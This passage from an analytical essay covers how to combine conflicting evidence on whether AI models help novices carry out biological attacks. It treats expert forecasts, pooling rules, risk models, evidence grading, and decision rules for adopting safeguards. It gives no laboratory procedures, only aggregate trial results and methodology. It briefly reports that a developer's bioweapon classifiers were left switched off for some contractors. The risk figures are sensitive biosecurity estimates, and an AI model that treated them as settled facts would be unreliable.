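Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, with the biosecurity experts' medians between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than knowledge of the field, but they don't draw a firm conclusion from one noisy result. None of the group differences they tested was statistically significant, but when they resampled the respondents, the ranking of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

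The virologists expected far too many novices to succeed, but they were better than the superforecasters at predicting how much AI helps, because the ratio between their two medians was closer to the result. (The ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the ratio a typical respondent had in mind.) Since the best forecasters of the baseline weren't the best forecasters of uplift, someone choosing whom to consult about uplift shouldn't rely on a ranking that mostly reflects the baseline.

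Participants in the trial also disagreed about how useful the models were. Hong and colleagues report that, over the weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that a language model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it was helping.

Respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 respondents who forecast the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, close to that of the whole group.

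Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The counts are more informative than the medians here, because Parry and colleagues give the first-round median for all 77 as 0.3% in the text but 0.2% in a footnote, a difference as large as the fall.

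A small revision is reasonable because the trial only weakly favours "no effect" over a doubling. But we can't attribute the whole revision to the trial, because respondents also saw each other's forecasts before answering again. The range of estimates narrowed a lot between the rounds. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that facts and discussion build consensus, though respondents may also have moved towards the group's view simply to conform.

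### Stating the update before the result

Respondents to the same survey also said how hypothetical results from a 2026 repeat of the trial, using newer models, would change their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a fivefold effect, their median estimate would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If 50% of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

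The risk rises less than the uplift, as one would expect. Part of the risk comes from accidents at professional laboratories, which don't depend on what novices can do, and an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

Stating such updates in advance makes it harder for experts to decide, after seeing a surprising result, that the study was irrelevant or that they had expected the result. An expert who has written down "0.7% if the effect is fivefold" can still change their mind, but has to explain why. METR says that registering predictions in advance gave the trial's team a very useful point of reference. It also notes that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, while this trial took a team of four more than a year. Agreeing on the updates beforehand at least removes the delay between getting a result and interpreting it.

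Advance updates can also expose inconsistent beliefs. An expert's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 0.3% now, and would move to 0.7% after a fivefold effect and to 0.2% after anything else. Those numbers fit together only if the expert gives the fivefold effect a probability of:

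(0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 20%

If the expert thinks a fivefold effect is much less likely than that, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The interviewer can ask which one the expert wants to change.

Respondents did not expect anything close to a fivefold effect soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they gave median forecasts for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from only 6% to 7.5%. This range shows how closely the forecasters' best guesses agree, not how uncertain each forecaster is or should be. The result of a repeat would probably fall outside it. With 77 people in the AI group, five successes is the only count within the range, and even if the true rate is exactly 7%, the chance of getting exactly five is about 18%.

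There is also a reason to think 7% is too low. The rough what-if calculation for newer models in the last section implied seven or eight completions among 77, or about 10%.

### Pooling several experts' probabilities

When experts still disagree after updating, someone has to choose a rule for combining their estimates. Suppose three experts put the annual risk of a large outbreak at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, which are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the survey.

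The arithmetic mean is (0.005 + 0.3 + 1) / 3, or about 0.44%. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 0.11%, about a quarter of the arithmetic mean.

There is a good argument for each rule. The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three experts is right and you have no idea which. It then also gives the right expected harm, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 1% adds a third of 1% to the overall risk, whatever the other two experts think. The geometric mean of odds can depend too much on an expert who is sure that nothing will happen. If the first expert's estimate falls from 0.005% to 0.00005%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 0.11% to 0.025%.

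An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after pooling. Suppose two experts assign probabilities of 20% and 80% to a doubling of success, then learn the laboratory counts, which have a likelihood ratio of 2.6 against a doubling. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled answer is 28% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 28%, while updating first gives 35%. An analyst who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore let each expert update on new evidence before pooling.

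For rare catastrophes, the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates seems the better default, because underestimating the risk usually does more harm than overestimating it, and a single very low estimate can't pull the mean down by much. Anyone who adds a further safety margin should know that this choice already includes some caution.

Neither rule accounts for how good each expert is. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed a method that does. Experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the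 high value.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. To get the expert's weight, the analyst multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Here are three invented experts who each answered ten questions:

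| True answers below low / low to middle / middle to high / above high | Calibration score | Share of weight if equally informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 | 0.68 | 87% |
| 2 / 3 / 3 / 2 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 3 / 2 / 2 / 3 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The third expert was overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside a range that should have contained nine. The method gives this expert almost no weight, even without a cut-off. But such a large penalty can depend on very few answers. If two of those six answers had fallen inside the range, one from above it and one from below, the expert would have matched the second row and scored more than fifty times as high.

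Now suppose these are the three experts who estimated the outbreak risk, and that the one who gave 0.3% has the middle calibration score:

| Rule | Pooled annual risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.44% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.11% |
| Cooke's weights, if the expert who said 1% did best | 0.91% |
| Cooke's weights, if the expert who said 0.005% did best | 0.05% |

The pooled risk depends heavily on who did best on ten questions, so those questions must test the kind of judgement that the real question requires. This is difficult because nobody has a set of resolved questions about AI-assisted outbreaks, and an expert who is well calibrated on the length of laboratory procedures may know nothing about terrorists' motives.

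Parry and colleagues did something similar to pick their 15 most accurate respondents. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the laboratory trial, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative ranges, and took the top 20%. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. But the 12 questions all concerned one trial in which novices did worse than expected. Anyone who generally doubts novices would have scored well on most of them, so they provide much less information than 12 questions from 12 different studies. METR has proposed running such trials about twice a year, mainly to check benchmarks, which would also gradually build a better set of calibration questions.

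### When every expert has read the same studies

Pooling is hardest when experts share evidence, as they nearly always do in this field. Suppose ten experts start undecided between "no effect" and "doubling", and each reads the laboratory trial. Each will then favour "no effect" by 2.6 to 1. Someone who treats the ten opinions as independent and multiplies the odds will conclude that the evidence is more than 13,000 to 1 against a doubling, even though all of it comes from the same nine people who finished three tasks.

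Averaging avoids this error but can lead to the opposite one, giving too little weight to evidence that only one expert has. Suppose two experts each start with a 50% probability of a doubling, and both read the trial. The first also has private evidence, perhaps from watching novices use a newer model, that favours a doubling by 3 to 1. The second has separate private evidence that favours it by 2 to 1.

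The first expert ends at 3/2.6, or 54%, and the second at 2/2.6, or 44%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 49%, while multiplying their odds counts the trial twice and gives 47%. The right answer counts each piece of evidence once:

1 × 3 × 2 / 2.6 = 2.3, which is a probability of 70%

This is higher than either expert's probability because each lacked the other's private evidence. It can't be calculated from 54% and 44% alone, so the analyst also has to ask each expert what evidence changed their estimate and by how much.

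Shared evidence also makes a large panel look more reliable than it is. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Estimates from 77 experts are about as informative as five independent estimates if the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.2, and about as informative as two if it is 0.5. Recruiting another hundred people who have read the same papers would add almost no information, whereas one person with different evidence could add a lot.

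Sources of evidence on uplift also share contributors. Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial and wrote METR's post about it, also wrote the bioterrorism risk assessment described below. Bridget Williams co-wrote the survey about the trial and helped run an earlier survey that the risk assessment uses. This is not improper in a small field, but readers should not count the trial, the survey and the risk assessment as three independent sources when they seem to support each other.

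Combining methods can also count the same evidence twice. This happens when an analyst averages the uplift studies and then combines the average with the opinions of experts who have already read those studies. To prevent this, the analyst can ask for the experts' opinions before they see the results and use those opinions as the prior. Alternatively, the analyst can give the experts the average and use their judgement as the final estimate.

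### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Uplift studies take months, and each covers only a few models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to get around this by asking experts to translate benchmark scores into risk. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks but intends it for biological and other risks too. It has six steps:

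1. Choose scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and method, and keeps a small set of combinations that history and plausibility support.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each necessary stage succeeds, and the harm if the attack succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using past incidents and statistics where they exist.
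4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. These are mostly benchmarks, each matched to the quantities for which its tasks are most relevant.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change for an AI system of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of total harm.

The separation in the second step matters because an uplift study usually measures only part of one factor. Suppose AI raises the success rate of an attack by a factor of 1.6, the number of attackers by 1.1 and the attempts per attacker by 1.5. Expected successful attacks then rise by a factor of about 2.6 (1.6 × 1.1 × 1.5), but even a perfect uplift study of the success rate would find only 1.6.

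The fifth step produces the uplift estimates. The team orders a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each one, it asks experts what the probability of a given stage would be if this were the hardest task the AI system could reliably solve. The answers form a curve that anyone can use to get an estimate from a new model's benchmark score, without consulting the experts again.

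The team collects answers using a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons, then answer again in private, and the analyst combines the second answers. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. Each expert can spend up to a month working part-time on one risk model.

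Murray and colleagues weight the experts equally and avoid a problem with composite estimates described earlier. Suppose one expert thinks an attacker has a 90% chance of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, while another thinks the reverse. Each expert puts the chance of completing both stages at 9%. Averaging their answers for each stage gives 50% and 50%, or 25% overall, which neither expert believes. Each run of the simulation instead draws one expert at random and uses that person's answers throughout, so the average stays at 9%.

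The team also tried replacing the experts with a language model prompted to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the same risk model, the simulated experts were more pessimistic than the human ones about how useful AI systems with top scores on one benchmark would be to attackers. When the team gave the language model two benchmarks of similar skills, its uplift estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. All five simulated experts draw on what the same model has learned, so treating their agreement as independent support is a particularly clear case of counting the same evidence five times.

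The curve from benchmark scores to uplift is the least reliable part of this method, at least for biology. Forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial had much the same task, because they knew how well the models did on tests and had to estimate how much those models would help people. Their median forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual result. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to uplift studies as routine inputs because benchmarks are cheap and can be rerun on every new model. That is a fair reason to use them between uplift studies, but an uplift study is still the best way to check the curve.

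The team accepts that the methods could agree and still all be wrong. It wants to register predictions for future cyber uplift studies and compare them with the results. It also warns that its models probably understate extreme outcomes, and that every estimate based on the benchmarks would be too low if testers failed to draw out what an AI system can do.

### Case studies, reference classes and forecasts together

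*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, estimates how much a given uplift result would change the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

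No single study provides any of the numbers that are harder to estimate, so Righetti collects several kinds of evidence for each and makes an overall judgement. For example, he estimates how many would-be attackers would keep trying from case studies of past plots, a survey, and figures for how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The case studies suggest that 46% to 58% of those who start are still trying after three months, and the survey suggests about 35%. He settles on 32%, with a range from 20% to 60%. He uses the diet comparison, a reference class (a set of cases similar enough to give a rough rate), only as a check. That seems right, since someone planning a murder may be more determined than someone on a diet.

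The evidence on laboratory success, before the trial by Hong and colleagues, disagreed much more:

| Source | Wet-lab biology PhDs | Science graduates without a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report based on 12 experts | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | About 11% | About 1% |
| Error rates in other technical work | About 13% | About 0.02% |
| Righetti's estimate (90% interval) | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) |

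He doesn't apply a pooling formula to these rows, so he can discount the error rates as a poor match, but readers can't reproduce the 20% or the 1%. Readers who disagree can enter their own numbers in an online version of the model.

According to his calculation from the survey's medians, about 85% of the expected successes among science graduates would come from people who keep trying for at least six months. This limits what we can learn from an eight-week trial, because the experts expected few people to succeed in that time anyway.

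Righetti then supposes that a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can recreate a moderately complex virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps with planning. The annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The two intervals overlap substantially, but the increase is less uncertain than the overlap suggests, because much of the uncertainty, such as how deadly an epidemic would be, affects both estimates equally.

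The hypothetical trial result accounts for only part of the sevenfold increase. Righetti also assumes that the AI system would double the success rate of PhDs, raise the success rate of people without a science degree tenfold, and double the share of non-PhDs who would try. Each assumption is plausible, but a developer whose trial found a 10-point gain would have evidence for only one of them.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because they could see Righetti's numbers. An earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a similar pattern among people who had not seen those numbers. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000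 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But Righetti used this survey for some of his inputs, so it is not a fully independent check either.

Righetti's result and the survey about the laboratory trial differ less when the increases in risk are expressed in percentage points. The survey seems to contradict his result because its respondents thought that even a 20-point gain would only about double the risk. But they added 0.4 percentage points to a risk of 0.3% that included accidents, while Righetti added about 0.85 points, and his reviewers 0.5 points, to a smaller risk that excluded accidents. These estimates of added risk are within about a factor of two of each other, although the definitions still differ in other ways, including the number of deaths.

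The laboratory trial is also more informative about Righetti's threshold than its risk ratio suggests. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −10 to 7, so the data count against a 10-point gain even though they can't exclude a doubling. If the risk ratio were at its upper limit of 2.62, the counts would fit best with about 3% succeeding without AI and 8% or 9% with it, a gain of about 5 points. Applying that ratio to a baseline of 6.6% would give a gain of 11 points, but this repeats the error of fixing the baseline. The trial used different tasks and a shorter period than Righetti's threshold requires, so it provides evidence about mid-2025 models but doesn't settle whether they met the threshold.

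### Agreeing in advance on what would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count for each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to exchanging critical papers, which rarely changes either side's mind.

One real disagreement about uplift would suit this approach. A sceptic thinks that novices fail in the laboratory because the work is physical, so better models will barely help. A worrier thinks that they failed in 2025 because the models gave wrong advice, so better models will help a lot. The two could agree to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and write down what each hypothesis predicts. In this invented example, the sceptic starts with a 10% probability that newer models help a lot, and the worrier starts with 80%:

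| Risk ratio in the new trial | Chance if newer models barely help | Chance if they help a lot | Sceptic moves from 10% to | Worrier moves from 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | 70% | 15% | 2% | 46% |
| 1.25 to 2 | 25% | 35% | 13% | 85% |
| Above 2 | 5% | 50% | 53% | 98% |

The last two columns follow from the others by Bayes' rule, so the parties need to negotiate only the two columns of predictions. They don't have to agree on their starting probabilities, and they may still disagree after updating. A ratio above 2 would move the sceptic from 10% to about even odds.

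The table also shows a weakness in the plan before anyone spends money on it. Under both hypotheses, there is a substantial chance of a ratio between 1.25 and 2, which would not change either party's view much. A larger trial would help, as would a task that more novices can complete, because either would reduce the overlap that chance creates between the two predictions.

The hardest part is usually the list of excuses. If the trial finds little effect, the worrier can say that eight weeks was too short or that novices hadn't learned to use the models well. If it finds a large effect, the sceptic can say that the tasks were easier than an attacker's or that the laboratory supplied all the materials. Some of these objections are good, and the parties should raise them while they can still lengthen the trial, train the participants or change the tasks. Their predictions should already account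 for any objections that the trial's design can't address. For example, a worrier who thinks that novices may use the models badly should give a low ratio more than a 15% chance, and will then have less reason to change their view if the trial finds one.

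## Deciding while the estimates still conflict

A developer with a finished model has to choose its safeguards even when the estimates of uplift conflict. This requires a fair summary of the evidence, a clear idea of which effects the evidence rules out, and some sense of the consequences of each possible mistake, but it doesn't require a single pooled estimate.

### Summarizing studies without averaging them

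*Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) is a guideline for reviewers who don't average effects. Its nine items require reviewers to report, among other things, how they grouped the studies, which common measure they used, which results they prioritized and how certain they are. A synthesis that follows the guideline can still be poor, but readers will be able to see what the reviewer did.

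The main biology studies could be grouped like this:

| Group | Results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novices doing laboratory work | Ratio 0.79 (153 people); ratio 3 on first attempts (10 people) | Very few successes |
| Novices answering questions and doing computer tasks | Ratio about 3.4 | Ten people took most of the tests |
| Novices writing plans | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high (Anthropic); no material uplift (Amazon) | Different models and pass marks |
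| PhD-level biologists doing written work | No significant effect (GPT-4); scores 1.97 and about 1.7 times as high (later models) | Different models and tasks |

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and the in silico study by Zhang and colleagues no longer seem to conflict, because they are in different rows. But grouping can hide disagreement. A reviewer who gave every study its own row would never find two that conflict, so SWiM's requirement to justify the groups is important.

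Many health organizations use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, likely publication bias, or indirectness, which means the studies don't quite match the question.

For the question of how much models from late 2026 help novices complete laboratory work, the laboratory trial starts with a GRADE rating of high. The trial had only nine successes, which could justify lowering the rating two levels for imprecision. The age of the models it tested could justify lowering it one more level for indirectness, to very low. In GRADE, "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate, but a hurried reader could easily misread it as meaning that the effect is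 small.

GRADE also keeps the certainty of the evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation. Its guidance allows a strong recommendation despite low certainty in a few situations, including when the potential harm is catastrophic. A panel could therefore strongly recommend safeguards while admitting that it doesn't know how large the uplift is.

### Agreement between methods with different biases

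*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2016) describes another approach. Researchers study the same causal question with several methods whose main biases are unrelated, and state in advance which way each bias probably shifts the estimate. If the methods still agree, bias is a less likely explanation for the result.

Epidemiologists have done this with breastfeeding. In Britain, richer mothers breastfeed more, so their children might do better because the family has more money. In the Brazilian city of Pelotas, breastfeeding had little to do with wealth. Breastfed children had higher IQ scores in both places, but lower body weight for their height only in Britain. This makes it more credible that breastfeeding raises IQ, and suggests that money explains the difference in weight.

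When conflicting estimates are biased in opposite directions, they can still put rough limits on the effect. The laboratory trial probably understates what novices could do after more practice with the models, while written tests probably overstate the effect on laboratory work. If so, and ignoring chance error, the true ratio for novices doing a typical laboratory task with mid-2025 models lies between 1.42 and about 3.4. These limits don't apply to newer models, because both studies used old ones and could therefore both understate the effect.

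Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers real misuse of its models, which is evidence with very different biases. The company looks at the speed, scale and depth of each actor's operations to try to judge how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it. These people had real motives, unlike volunteers in a trial. But Anthropic can study only the misuse it detects, and it has no comparison group.

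In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects to relying on agreement in this way. He argues that different kinds of evidence often disagree, and that scientists have no generally accepted rule for combining them when they do. It is also hard to tell when two methods are different enough for their agreement to mean much.

He is right that triangulation doesn't supply such a rule. Someone who trusts randomized laboratory trials most and someone who trusts benchmarks most can read the same uplift studies and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. But a decision may not require them to agree. If safeguards are worthwhile under every reasonable weighting of the evidence, the developer can adopt them without settling the dispute. If the choice does depend on the weights, the developer at least knows what the dispute is about.

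### Describing how AI helps

Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed description to significance tests partly because, they argue, neither regulation nor design currently requires a single yes-or-no answer.

Their Los Alamos pilot shows how useful such detail can be. They published each participant's result for each day, which showed that five of the six failures on first attempts happened on the second day. A significance test on ten people would not have revealed this pattern. In early runs, volunteers also received instructions from a version of ChatGPT with voice and video to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team suggests that developers could make models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, a safeguard that could not be derived from a risk ratio.

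The published details also let readers check the results. The team counted an attempt as successful if a final laboratory test detected the intended product. Two of the five people without AI and three of the five with it succeeded by that definition within two attempts, but the published text gives three and four. For first attempts, applying the definition lowers the ratio of successes with AI to successes without it from 3 to 2.

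Description also requires many participants. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest setting the size of the AI group to 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people.

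The team's claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer is less convincing. A developer either releases a model with a particular safeguard or doesn't. Describing the uplift can help design the safeguard, but someone still has to decide whether it is worth having.

### The sceptical reading of 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies of language models and biological attacks. One was a classroom exercise with no comparison group. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant effect, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. The paper concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk lacked scientific support. It also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies, so the studies were less independent than they looked.

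Their first argument was that language models added little to what people could already find online. Early scepticism generally relied on this argument, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The evidence for it was weak even in 2024, because the studies were so small that they could have missed a substantial effect. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged the small samples and said that future models might be different, but still wrote that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk. The in silico study has since found that mid-2025 models had a large effect on written and computer tasks, so the argument no longer holds for those tasks.

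The second argument was that information is only an early step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected access to information with the later steps. This argument has held up better. The laboratory trial began to test that connection and found no significant effect, though newer models may no longer give some of the wrong advice that held its participants back.

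Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create false reassurance by assuming that attackers need tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn by doing. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier, but not how many others tried and failed or how much harder biology would be.

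### Which effects can a study rule out?

A trial that finds no significant effect can still exclude large ones. Researchers choose a level of concern, such as a fivefold increase, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the core tasks had an upper limit of 2.62. That excludes a fivefold effect, but not a doubling, for the average novice using mid-2025 models in that setting.

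With so few successes, the exact upper limit depends on how it is calculated. A more conservative method, which considers only how the nine successes split between the two groups, gives about 3.7. That still rules out a fivefold effect, but not a threefold one.

The exclusion also applies only to the average. If everyone started with the same chance of success, and AI made 5% of users ten times as likely to succeed but had no effect on the rest, the average ratio would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. That is well below either limit, even though a few people would have become far more dangerous.

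Excluding a doubling takes a much larger trial, particularly if the task is hard. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance that the 95% interval ends below 2:

| Success without AI | If AI has no effect | If AI raises success by a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 510 | 1,640 |
| 30% | 75 | 230 |

The laboratory trial had about 76 people in each group. That would have been enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate if 30% of novices could complete the tasks unaided and AI made no difference. But success was near 6%, so the trial had little chance of ruling out a doubling. A team that wants to rule out an effect of a given size should therefore choose a task of moderate difficulty, even though an easier task may resemble an attack less closely.

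### Choosing between two conflicting probabilities

Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent a loss of 100 units and would cost 5. One study implies a 2% probability that the loss will happen without the safeguard, and another implies 40%. (No uplift study measures such a probability directly. Someone has to put its result into a model of the whole risk.)

If *w* is the weight given to the second study, the safeguard is worth its cost when:

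2% × (1 − *w*) + 40% × *w* > 5%

*w* > 3/38, or about 8%

The developer doesn't have to settle which study is right, because even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the reassuring study is correct should still adopt the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 30 units, the second study would need more than 28/38, or about 74%, of the weight to justify adopting it.

This is the expected-loss rule, which means choosing the option with the lowest average loss. It requires a value for *w*, but two other well-known rules don't. The worst-case rule means choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in hindsight.

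| | Expected loss if the 2% study is right | Expected loss if the 40% study is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard costing 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| No safeguard | 2 | 40 | 35 |
| Safeguard costing 30 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| No safeguard | 2 | 40 | 10 |

The first two rows show one choice and the last two show another. At a cost of 5, both rules favour the safeguard. At a cost of 30, the worst-case rule still favours it, because 30 is less than the worst-case expected loss of 40. Minimax regret doesn't, because accepting a cost of 30 to avoid an expected loss of 2 would be a larger mistake than skipping the safeguard and facing an expected loss of 40.

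| Rule | Adopt the safeguard if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, 10% weight on the 40% study | 5.8 |
| Expected loss, equal weights | 21 |
| Minimax regret | 21 |
| Worst case | 40 |

In this example, minimax regret gives the same answer as equal weights, so someone who chooses it to avoid assigning probabilities acts as if the two studies were equally credible, even if one is much better. The worst-case rule is more extreme, and it depends on what counts as the worst case. If the worst case is the catastrophe itself rather than the 40% estimate, the developer should accept any loss up to 100 units to avoid it, whatever the studies find.

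Expected loss is the best rule when the evidence gives some reason to prefer one study. The other two rules are useful checks. If all three agree, as they do for the cheap safeguard with equal weights, arguing about the weights is mostly a waste of time.

Developers usually have more than two options. A partial measure, such as giving only vetted users access to some biological capabilities, might cost 5 and halve the risk. The expected loss would then be 5 + 1 = 6 if the first study is right and 5 + 20 = 25 if the second is. This measure beats doing nothing once the second study gets more than 21% of the weight, compared with 74% for the safeguard that costs 30.

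The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts. Many favoured such partial measures at several points, including screening DNA orders and monitoring for outbreaks. Some called monitoring and response "no-regret" capacity because it helps against many threats. That is a little optimistic, since the report also describes how BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological attacks in cities, lost trust because harmless natural microbes kept setting it off.

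A safeguard that only partly works also changes the calculation. If it costs 5 units but prevents only half the loss, its cost is 10% of what it averts, and the second study needs 21% of the weight instead of 8%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some of Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A developer that tolerates an uncertain estimate because it has a safeguard has to check that the safeguard is switched on.

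### When is another study worth waiting for?

Another study is useful for a decision only if it could change what the developer does. In the example above, the developer could start by weighting the two studies equally, then consider a hypothetical third study that would show for certain which one was right.

If using a safeguard means losing 5 units, the developer would adopt it even without a study. After a perfect study, the developer would drop the safeguard if the 2% estimate proved right and keep it otherwise. The average loss would then be (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5, so the study is worth at most 1.5 units. If using the safeguard means losing 30 units, the developer would go without it and expect to lose 21. A perfect study would lower the average loss to (2 + 30) / 2 = 16, so it is worth at most 5.

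Real studies are less reliable. If a study identifies the correct estimate only 80% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves the second estimate with 20% of the weight. That is above the 8% threshold, so the developer would keep the cheap safeguard whatever the study found.

| | Value of a perfect study | Value of an 80% reliable study |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard costs 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safeguard costs 30 | 5 | 1.2 |

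If the loss at stake were $1 billion, 1.2 units would be $12 million, several times the $1.9 million that the laboratory trial cost. A developer considering an expensive safeguard should therefore be willing to pay for a fairly good study. If the safeguard is cheap, the developer should just adopt it, though someone else may still have reason to fund the study because it could inform decisions about other models.

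The time a study takes can matter more than its price. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over a year and the study takes three months. Releasing the model without the cheap safeguard until the results arrive adds an expected (21 − 5) / 4 = 4 units of loss, while even a perfect study would be worth only about 1.1 units over the remaining nine months. If the developer wants the study, it should adopt the safeguard first and consider removing it once the results arrive.

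If a trial takes longer than a model stays current, its results come too late for that model's release. One expert at the meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Benchmarks that anyone can run on new models would shorten the delay. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest building them from the findings of a few large trials that show exactly where AI helps people.

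### What developers have done

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had settled how much uplift the model gave. It later explained that it did so because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

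Few companies were running trials at the time. A July 2025 table in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covers. The table leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study, so it probably includes only trials of newer models.

The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts even less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

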